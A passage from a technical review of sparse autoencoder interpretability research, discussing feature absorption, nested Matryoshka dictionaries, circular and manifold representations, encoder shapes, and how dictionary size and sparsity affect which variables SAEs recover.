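Dorrell also checked whether real SAEs meet the conditions. The main test used an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with text from the web. Among the roughly 3,700 atoms that were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs broke the rule. Dorrell then applied the same SAE, unchanged, to other layers:

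| Layer | Share of variance left unexplained | Pairs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (used in training) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Unfamiliar text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. In English text, one atom responded to foreign words such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, this atom was active so widely that an atom for "as" and "like" was never active without it. The change of data caused this nesting, because in English such grammar atoms are almost always active without the foreign-word atom (for one of them, in 2,115 of 2,129 activations).

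Dorrell proposes the conditions as a way to detect, with little computation, that a dictionary no longer fits its data. The table suggests that they are not very sensitive. No pair broke the rule at layers 7 and 9, although the unexplained variance there was about twice its value at layer 8. Only three pairs broke it at layer 10, where the reconstruction was worse than a constant guess.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that the atoms are right, because a single input on which only the specific atom is active can be enough to pass. The partly absorbed atoms in the toy model with 5 per cent exceptions would pass easily. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the tests covered only pairs and a limited selection of larger groups.

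### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption by changing the training objective. Their Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 atoms have to rebuild each activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The objective adds up the errors at all five sizes.

Suppose "dog" is among the first 2,048 atoms and "labrador" comes later. The smallest dictionary must then reconstruct labradors without the "labrador" atom. Its squared error on each labrador is 1 if "dog" is active and 2 if "dog" is inactive. Unless the sparsity penalty is large, this extra error outweighs the penalty that absorption would save by keeping "dog" inactive.

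On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active atoms, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. It also needed an average of one atom per letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's atom for female words failed to activate on "Lily" and "Sue". A Matryoshka SAE had a general atom that activated on both names, as well as separate atoms for them. Nesting reduced explained variance from 72 to 70 per cent and made training take about 50 per cent longer.

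Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and splitting come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits. The hedging experiments suggest a less optimistic view, because the innermost dictionary is effectively a small SAE, and small SAEs hedge. That level has no labrador atom, so the best dog atom is again tilted towards v₂, and the method reduces absorption by increasing hedging.

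In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner dictionaries less weight. Absorption subtracts specific variables from the general atom's encoder, while hedging adds them, so the two errors can cancel at the right weight. In a toy model with one general variable and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect recovery. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs whose weights were multiplied by about 0.75 at each step inwards beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, though not all. The researchers don't expect a single set of weights to suit every atom, because the balance depends on how often each specific variable occurs with its general one.

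Nesting doesn't determine which atoms an SAE learns, either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the same useful atoms may not reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead approaches nested variables with matching pursuit, an encoder that selects one atom at a time. Costa and colleagues tried the same encoder on handwritten digits.

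## Variables that do not fit on one direction

In the dog and labrador example, each variable had its own direction, and the coefficient on that direction measured how much of the variable was present. This works for a variable that comes in larger and smaller amounts, but days of the week have no smallest or largest value. Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday, and a straight line that starts on Monday would put Sunday at the far end. A circle gives all seven days the right neighbours, but it lies in a plane, so each position on it needs two coordinates.

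An activation can still be a sum in this case, with each active variable contributing a point from its own plane or larger subspace. But the assumption that one atom can represent one variable fails.

### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) treats a variable as needing several dimensions only if it cannot be split into independent variables or into variables that never occur together. Latitude and longitude vary more or less independently, so two separate variables describe a place equally well. Breeds of dog never occur together, so each can have its own atom. A circle does need two dimensions, because its two coordinates are usually both non-zero and each limits the other.

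When a variable occupies a plane, Engels and colleagues expected an SAE to cover that plane with many atoms pointing in similar directions. They therefore grouped atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the days and months did too. An automatic score based on their definition of a multi-dimensional feature ranked the three GPT-2 groups 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. They could not say why they found so few other interpretable examples.

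"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circular representations of weekdays and months to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. In early layers, moving the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane found from the SAE atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted with labelled examples. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the weekday questions, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

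The later paper *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle of months. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons as for other sums, and then converts 14 to February. When the model's internal result for "6+8=" was copied into a question about months, it usually answered "February". The earlier interventions are compatible with this finding because they changed the starting day or month, which the circle stores, and that would have changed the answer under either method.

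The weekday circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving a day's activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

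On this evidence, the weekdays are seven separate points that lie in a plane. An SAE with one atom for each day would describe them fairly well, but it would not capture the order of the days because its atoms are unordered.

### When a single quantity needs a curve

Temperature is one number, and it has a natural order, so a single direction might seem enough. Whether it is enough depends on what the network has to do with it. At a language model's last layer, each atom adds to the scores of the possible next words in fixed proportions. Suppose many weather reports contain the phrase "The temperature that day was", followed by "cold", "mild" or "hot". Let an atom with coefficient a add nothing to the score of "cold", a to "mild" and 2a to "hot". The ratio of two words' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so

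P(mild) / P(cold) = eᵃ and P(hot) / P(mild) = eᵃ

Both ratios always rise with a. If nothing else affects the scores, "hot" is the most likely word at every positive a, and "mild" is never the single most likely. One atom therefore cannot produce a smooth change from "cold" through "mild" to "hot" by itself. Adding constant offsets to the scores can fix this case. With −2 added to "mild" and −8 to "hot", "cold" is most likely up to a = 2, "mild" between 2 and 6, and "hot" above 6. But each ratio still has to change by a fixed factor for each unit increase in a.

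One direction plus an offset is not enough when the ratio between two words' probabilities has to rise and then fall as a variable increases. For example, "pleasant" becomes more likely relative to "unpleasant" as a freezing day warms up, then less likely again in a heatwave. The network therefore needs at least two directions, with coefficients that change at different rates, so temperature traces a curve. Someone who examined the dictionary atom for only one of these directions would see one component of a fitted function and might not recognise it as temperature.

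*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Changing the activation within those six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line.

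Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the curve. On a straight line, 150 positions would either lie too close together to distinguish or require some enormous activations. A curve also lets the model rotate the current count, which is impossible in one dimension, until it lines up with the width of earlier lines of text. This alignment signals that the end of the line is near.

The dictionary had 10 million atoms and represented the character count with ten of them. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and at most counts two were active. Together the ten closely reconstructed the curve. The atoms also gave the researchers a starting point, after attempts with probes alone had made little progress. Still, the researchers describe having so many separate pieces as a "complexity tax" on the explanation. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold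 in Open LLMs* repeats the study on public models. The atoms again had hill-shaped responses to position, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

### Cutting a circle into pieces

When n atoms are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only one may be active, the reconstruction error is largest for a point halfway between two neighbouring atoms, at an angle of π/n from each. The best coefficient for either atom is cos(π/n), which leaves a squared error of sin²(π/n). If both atoms may be active, they reconstruct the point exactly, and their coefficients have an L1 norm of 1/cos(π/n).

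| Atoms | Arc covered by each atom | Worst squared error, one active | L1 at that point, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 50% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 14.6% | 1.08 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 3.8% | 1.02 |
| 64 | 5.6° | 0.24% | 1.00 |

With 64 atoms and one active at a time, reconstruction is almost perfect, but no atom represents the angle. Each atom represents one small arc, and nothing in the dictionary indicates which 64 atoms belong together or in what order. If two atoms can be active at once, four are enough for exact reconstruction, one for each direction along each axis. The L1 penalty still falls as the dictionary grows, because atoms that point closer to a data point can reconstruct it with a smaller sum of coefficients. The penalty favoured the combined labrador atom for the same reason.

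*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves general versions of both results. Suppose a variable's values fill part of a d-dimensional space, but only k atoms may be active, with k less than d. To keep the error below a length ε, the number of atoms must grow at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d − k)/k). With one active atom, halving ε doubles this lower bound in two dimensions, where the exponent is 1, and multiplies it by 32 in six dimensions, where the exponent is 5. Once k reaches d, the same d atoms suffice for any ε.

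The other theorem shows that adding a suitable extra direction strictly lowers the L1 objective, even when the dictionary already contains a full set of axes for the variable. The proof assumes that each code is optimal for its input, and it doesn't cover TopK.

Tiling could also crowd out other variables, because an atom that refines a common circle is not available for a rare concept. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this trade-off. A feature manifold is their term for a variable whose values form a curve or surface. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common variable falls as 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a variable with n atoms falls as 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of variables the SAE discovers grows in proportion to the number of atoms, N. If β is smaller, it grows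 only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many variables. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million atoms discovered only 3 million variables because most of its atoms went to a single very common manifold.

It is uncertain whether SAEs use large numbers of atoms to represent a single variable in practice. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on shapes whose points were all at a fixed distance from the origin, the SAEs used thousands of atoms on some of the shapes. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, adding atoms stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Varying distance is probably more realistic, since the weekday representations that Engels and colleagues found also vary in strength.

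The encoder probably explains the apparent conflict with the theorem that extra directions always help. An atom with a fixed threshold that covers a narrow arc at distance 1 covers a wider one at distance 2, so a one-pass encoder cannot tile both distances equally finely. The theorem does not have this restriction because it allows a separately optimised code for every input.

There is little evidence of runaway tiling in real networks. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few atoms that were nearly parallel to another atom. SAEs for InceptionV1, an image classifier, had more, but these might have been duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the character count with similar atoms, although some atoms split according to line width. This result may not extend to other curves, because a count that starts at zero may be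 easier to divide consistently than a circle with no starting point.

### The shapes that encoders assume

An encoder's rule for activating atoms also limits which variables it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out the shape that each common rule suits and proposes a new encoder, SpaDE. Each SpaDE atom responds to inputs near its prototype, a point in activation space. The coefficients always add up to 1, but the number of active atoms can vary.

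| Encoder | Where an atom is active | Variables it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from everything else |
| TopK | Where its value is among the k largest | Those that differ in angle and have equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near its prototype, compared with other prototypes | Those that lie at a distance from one another |

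In the first test, the data were clusters of points in a plane, each standing for one concept. Some clusters were far from the origin, where a straight line could separate them from the rest. Others were nearer the origin, with other clusters farther out. The score for each cluster was the F1 of its best atoms, the same measure used in the first-letter tests. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK had middling scores on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

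Another test used five clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. A single k therefore cannot suit both simple and complex concepts, because a k large enough for the complex ones allows far too many active atoms for the simple ones. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE adjusted the number of active atoms to each cluster.

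Hindupur and colleagues then trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech. Here too, different parts of speech needed different values of k. The best SpaDE atoms reached an F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech.

For natural data, SAEs with 200 atoms were trained on activations from DINOv2, a vision network that learns from images without labels, for photographs of ten kinds of object. SpaDE's best atoms matched the classes more closely than those of the other SAEs, with perfect F1 scores for some classes, including tench, French horns and petrol pumps. In the other SAEs, atoms for different classes were often active together. Other SpaDE atoms responded to parts such as hands, fins and dogs' ears. An SAE on a vision network can therefore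 find objects and their parts, which dictionaries trained on pixels did not, because the network has already done much of the processing needed to recognise them.

These tests suit SpaDE because they treat concepts as mutually exclusive clusters, which a distance-based encoder is well suited to finding. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping concepts may behave differently and that SpaDE's atoms can become too specialised. In the first test, SpaDE split one of the clusters in two. A local atom also fits a continuous variable poorly, because it covers only one piece of it. It is more certain that the rules are not interchangeable, so a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

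*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the DINO vision model, describes concepts as regions rather than directions. The model's attention heads combine information from different places in an image. Each head outputs a weighted average, and the network adds these averages. The activation for one patch of an image could then be a mixture of landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. Information about a patch's position is low-dimensional but not sparse, because it fits into two dimensions and is relevant to every patch.

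### Reading atoms as a group

SAE atoms that each capture a piece of a curve can still be useful if someone reads them together. The ten character-count atoms together contain the count, just as the hundred cross atoms in the tile example contained the class "cross". In both cases, the group is hard to find without knowing the variable in advance.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) distinguishes three outcomes when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a variable that lies along a curve. In capture, a small fixed set of atoms spans the whole curve and is active everywhere on it. In shattering, different atoms cover different stretches. In dilution, many overlapping atoms share the curve, and no small set accounts for it. On artificial data, a TopK SAE went from shattering to capture to dilution as k, the number of atoms active per input, increased.

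They then tested five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with variables such as colour, temperature and year. Rebuilding a curve took far more atoms than it had dimensions, so the SAEs usually diluted the curve. For the year variable, most of the SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so activated once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to recover the groups. Engels and colleagues had used cosine similarity, which can fail because atoms for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model from physics. For each pair of atoms, it estimates whether activity in one makes activity in the other more or less likely, after accounting for how often each is active and for all the other atoms. The link is positive between atoms that jointly span a curve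 and negative between atoms that each cover a different part of it.

In a small test with three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often atoms were active together, but cosine similarity did not. Without labels, the method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a full SAE, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing. A negative link alone doesn't prove that two atoms share a curve, because separate categories, such as dog breeds, also exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because atoms that respond to several unrelated things blur the links.

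If different sets of atoms can tile the same curve, two training runs may learn different atoms even though both represent the curve well. This could explain some of the differences between runs that Nelson and colleagues found on Pythia. It would not make the individual atoms more meaningful, but it suggests comparing the subspaces spanned by groups of atoms as well as the atoms themselves.

Another approach is to build the groups into the dictionary. The objective then limits the number of active groups and leaves the coefficients within an active group free. For a circle, one group of two atoms counts the same towards this limit at every angle, so the objective does not favour adding more. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. The best-matching group explained 93 to 97 per cent of a shape's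 variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE.

Researchers studying vision networks found that a set of well-known curve detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, all read from one continuous structure. In DINOv3, they found groups of atoms that represent shadows and lighting. Dictionaries trained on pixels could not represent lighting with a fixed atom because lighting multiplies pixel values, whereas a dictionary adds its atoms together. A trained network can convert the effect of lighting into a form that a sum of atoms can represent.

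Dalili and Mahdavi's version also learns how many dimensions each group needs. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 atoms from an ordinary SAE because they responded to month names, but only 8 groups from their own method, one of which contained the complete circle. On GPT-2, their method had less absorption than an ordinary SAE but worse reconstruction. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects to guide the training of such groups for vision networks. One of its groups responded to baseball gloves in six images, though this was a selected illustration.

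With grouped atoms, the objective identifies only the subspace each group spans, not the variables within it, because rotating the axes inside a group changes the coefficients without changing the reconstruction or the number of active groups. The objective may also merge variables that should be separate, since merging can reduce the number of active groups. If "dog" and "labrador" share a group of two atoms, each labrador needs one active group instead of two. The merged group avoids the problem of a "dog" atom that stays inactive on labradors, but a researcher still has to find the direction for "dog" inside the group.

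## Choosing how many atoms exist and how many may be active

Researchers have to choose the dictionary's size and how sparse its codes should be before training, whether atoms come singly or in groups. Since nobody knows the true values, most use customary ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, uses four times as many atoms as dimensions and sets the penalty weight so that about 50 atoms are active on average. The target is about 80 for the part of one network that produces the robot's actions.

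Papers on SAEs usually present sparsity as a trade-off. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower curve, which implies that any reasonably low L0 is acceptable. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct L0 and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it.

### Too few active atoms

Suppose the directions for "rain" and "umbrella" have length 1 and are at right angles. Rain appears alone in 15 per cent of inputs, an umbrella alone in another 15 per cent, and both together in 10 per cent. The dictionary has two atoms, but only one may be active for each input.

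When only one atom may be active, the true atoms exactly reconstruct every input that contains one variable. An input with both loses one of them, which gives a squared error of 1, so the average error over all inputs is 0.10. Tilting the rain atom until it is 0.89 "rain" plus 0.45 "umbrella" makes the error 0.2 on every rainy input, with or without an umbrella, and inputs with only an umbrella are still exact. Rainy inputs make up a quarter of the total, so the average error falls to 0.05, half that of the true dictionary. If both atoms could be active together, the true dictionary would have no error and tilting would only do harm.

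This resembles hedging, except that the dictionary has enough atoms but cannot use them all at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for orthogonal variables, assuming that the encoder and dictionary share weights and there is no constant offset. They show that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum whenever some inputs contain more variables than the number of atoms allowed to be active.

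They then checked this by training SAEs on five artificial variables, with an average of two active per input. The first variable was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct dictionary, but training mixed some of the first variable into each of the other four atoms. When the correlation was negative, the amount mixed in was negative. In a language model, an atom for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter variable, because the two subjects rarely occur together.

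The experiment doesn't match the proof exactly. According to the proof, an atom will pick up a positive amount of any variable it has to stand in for, but in the experiment uncorrelated variables did not mix at all. This is probably because the trained SAEs had a constant offset. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing variable, so the atoms pick up only what correlation predicts beyond that average.

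A larger test had 50 variables, with an average of 11 active. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true variables. At 18 it still learned many of them, but at 5 every atom was a mixture of variables. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one, so someone choosing from the usual plot of error against sparsity would pick the wrong dictionary. SAEs that started with too many active atoms and were brought down to 11 during training recovered the variables, but those that started with too few and were brought up to 11 did not fully recover them.

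### Looking for the right number

For real networks, where the true variables are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. If two atoms at right angles both take on 0.3 of the same extra variable, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average. In the test with 50 variables, the average was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

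In SAEs with 32,768 atoms trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 did best on more than 100 tasks in which a classifier had to detect a labelled concept from a few atoms. Most of the public SAEs surveyed had an L0 below 100.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that 40 or 50 active atoms are too few for these models, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true number. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the similarity measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The measure also works best when the true directions are nearly at right angles. If related variables have similar directions, as "Christmas" and "December" may, the dictionary with the least overlap is not necessarily the true one.

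There may be no single correct setting either. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma atoms seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the setting was too low for some atoms and too high for others. JumpReLU worked better at high L0 values than an encoder with one threshold for all atoms.

### Larger dictionaries

If small dictionaries failed only because they had too few atoms, larger ones should converge on a complete list of variables. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 atoms on GPT-2 small and two more on Gemma 2 2B.

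Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, moves atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Atoms that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Atoms that resembled existing ones usually increased the error, because the stitched SAE represented the same thing twice. The researchers had to swap these atoms for their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

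Some of the swapped atoms resembled several atoms in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations of those atoms. In Leask and colleagues' example, a small dictionary has separate atoms for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has room for a "blue square" atom. The sparsity penalty favours the combined atom, as it favoured an atom for "the" in mathematical writing.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the 49,152 atoms using about four of 2,304 new ones. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with E. A language model given descriptions of an atom's parts picked the correct atom from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the atoms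 of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

The decomposition explained 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms' directions, and some of the unexplained part could be a direction for Einstein alone. An atom that has absorbed a general variable would split in the same way. The combined labrador atom is an equal mixture of "dog" and "labrador", although the network in that example has a separate direction for labradors. Being able to split an atom therefore shows that its direction is not a pure variable, but it doesn't show that the network has no variable for Einstein.

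Dorrell shows that if the dictionary can grow without limit, the L1 penalty's preference for combinations gives each ray its own atom at the optimum. A ray is a set of points that lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant offset and differ only in distance. Each ray gets its own atom because one atom aimed straight at a data point gives a smaller L1 than two atoms that point in different directions. For cross-shaped data, which has four rays, an SAE with 30 atoms used only four. Text has far more rays, so splitting could continue well beyond any practical dictionary size. A larger penalty weight λ stops the splitting sooner, because a new atom cannot help once every point's remaining error is shorter than λ/2.

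Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, partly because their theory fixes the number of active atoms at its true value. If blue and square vary in strength independently, their sums fill part of a plane, which no single "blue square" atom can cover. When two atoms are allowed and using only one earns no reward, replacing "blue" and "square" with combinations has less advantage. Their theory also predicts that a general variable lost to splitting should return in a still larger dictionary.

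This was tested with word beginnings, places and species, where the hierarchy is known. Recovery was best at every level of the hierarchy in the two largest dictionaries, with 65,536 and 131,072 atoms. In a dictionary of 512 atoms, one atom responded to at least 88 per cent of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best atom for "a" still responded to the "ah" words, but to only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in each of the other three groups. Recovery of "a" improved again in much larger dictionaries.

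However, the largest dictionaries were also allowed 128 active atoms, while those with up to 4,096 atoms were allowed 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries the larger allowance, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from overly strict sparsity. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs averaged only 35 to 44 active atoms, so some of the combinations they found may have the same cause. Nobody has shown this for GPT-2, and Peng and colleagues studied models that turn whole texts into vectors, so the results are not directly comparable.

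Leask and colleagues broke down the atoms of a large dictionary into parts that resembled those of a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues treated the atoms of their largest dictionary as basic and broke down those of smaller ones. For example, an atom that responded to both mathematical transforms and Transformers toys became a mixture of separate atoms for each. Either calculation can succeed regardless of which dictionary is closer to the network's own variables.

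### What a rare variable is worth

Reconstruction error is an average over inputs, so leaving out a rare variable adds less error than leaving out an equally strong common one. Suppose a variable is present in a fraction p of inputs with strength s, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. If no atom represents it, it adds s² to the squared error whenever it appears, or ps² on average. A variable present once in 100,000 inputs therefore adds a thousandth as much error as an equally strong one present once in 100. It would have to be about 32 times as strong to add the same amount.

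The L1 penalty reduces the gain from a new atom to p(s − λ/2)², which leaves the ratio of gains between equally strong variables unchanged. Michaud and colleagues conclude that an optimal SAE learns simple variables of equal strength in order of frequency. But the next atom could also represent a combination of variables that already have atoms, instead of a rare variable. The table compares three uses for one more atom when λ = 0.2 and every variable has strength 1.

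| Use of the atom | How often it is active | Total reduction in the objective per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A new common variable | 1 in 100 | 8,100 |
| A combination of two variables that already have atoms | 1 in 1,000 | 107 |
| A new rare variable | 1 in 100,000 | 8.1 |

The combination adds no information, but the objective rewards representing it 13 times as much as representing the rare variable. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore add many finer versions of familiar atoms before it adds an atom for a rare variable.

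Rare variables are also slow to learn, because an atom's direction changes only on inputs where the atom is active. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) rescale the training steps so that rare and common variables are learned at the same rate near the solution. On Gemma 2 2B, their method kept improving at detecting labelled concepts as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 atoms, while other SAEs largely levelled off. The method also replaces the one-pass encoder with an iterative one, so the rescaling may not explain all of the improvement.

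How often an atom is active during training also affects what it can learn. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) generated data in which all variables were equally common, then adjusted each atom's encoder so that the atom was active on a chosen share of inputs. Atoms reliably learned variables only when this share was close enough to the variables' frequency, an effect the researchers call neuron resonance. According to their theory, the share should lie roughly between f and the smaller of √f and d × f, where f is the variable's frequency and d is the number of dimensions.

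In a network with thousands of dimensions, an atom for a variable present in 1 in 100 inputs may be active on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 inputs. For a variable present in 1 in 100,000 inputs, the range is from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 316. An atom active on 1 per cent of inputs therefore suits the first variable but is active too often for the second. These figures ignore constants and apply the theory to variables that occur at different frequencies, which the proof doesn't cover.

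Chen and colleagues therefore divide the atoms into groups with different target frequencies, typically from 10 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. They tested this on 128 artificial variables, with 3 active in half the inputs and 20 in the other half. Their method recovered all of them. A TopK SAE recovered 98 per cent with k = 20 but only 24 per cent with k = 30, so allowing too many active atoms can also reduce recovery. However, the new method recovered only 4 per cent when its target frequencies were wrong. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, just 0.37 per cent of the new method's atoms had a near-exact match in another training run, compared with 0.32 per cent for TopK.

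### Are different sizes different levels of description?

One reply to these results is that dictionaries of different sizes, like maps at different scales, can all be accurate, so no single size has to be the correct one. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

Comparing dictionary size to the scale of a map works for some kinds of splitting. "Dog" and "labrador" can both be real variables, and a dictionary with atoms for breeds is more detailed than one with atoms for species. The comparison works less well for the other failures. A map of a country leaves out streets but still shows the region they are in, whereas the smallest GPT-2 dictionary had no atom close to "make sure". An atom for words starting with S that is inactive on "short" is wrong at any scale. A poetry atom with a negative Harry Potter component is also wrong,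 and changing the dictionary size would not correct it if L0 stayed too low.

Even where the reply works, accepting it means giving up the idea that the data determine a single list of variables. Whether "dog" appears on the list then depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. This need not be true of every atom, since most atoms in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries of 4,096 persisted at every larger size, and common atoms were more likely to persist. For the other atoms, a claim that the network has a particular variable needs evidence from the network itself, such as the intervention that showed Gemma using "starts with S" on the word "short".

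## Where training goes wrong when the true variables are known

An SAE trained on a language model can learn a bad atom because the activations are not sparse sums, the dictionary is the wrong size, L0 is too low, or training stopped at a poor solution. Artificial data can rule out the first three causes. The researcher draws the true directions, decides how often each variable is active, adds up the directions of the active variables and trains the SAE on the sums. The data are then sparse sums by construction, and the researcher can set the number of atoms and L0 correctly and easily check each atom against the direction it should match.

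Failure on artificial data is more informative than success, because a real network's activations probably break assumptions that the artificial data satisfy. But artificial data may also be harder in one way, since most of these tests use random directions, and a trained network may arrange its directions so that they interfere less.

### Thirty-two variables for every dimension

Conjecture's early test had two true directions for every dimension. SAEs for language models often have 32 atoms per dimension or more, so Korznikov and colleagues used 32 true directions per dimension. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from an average of 20 of them, with a typical strength of 1. Every SAE had 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of directions and the average number used per data point.

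In one version of the data, every variable was active on 0.625 per cent of the points. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 0.0003 per cent to 6 per cent, with a long tail like the one researchers see in real SAEs. The table shows the share of true directions that each type of SAE recovered. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so its number of active atoms averages 20 but can differ between inputs.

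| SAE | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 directions | 7 to 9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7 to 9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

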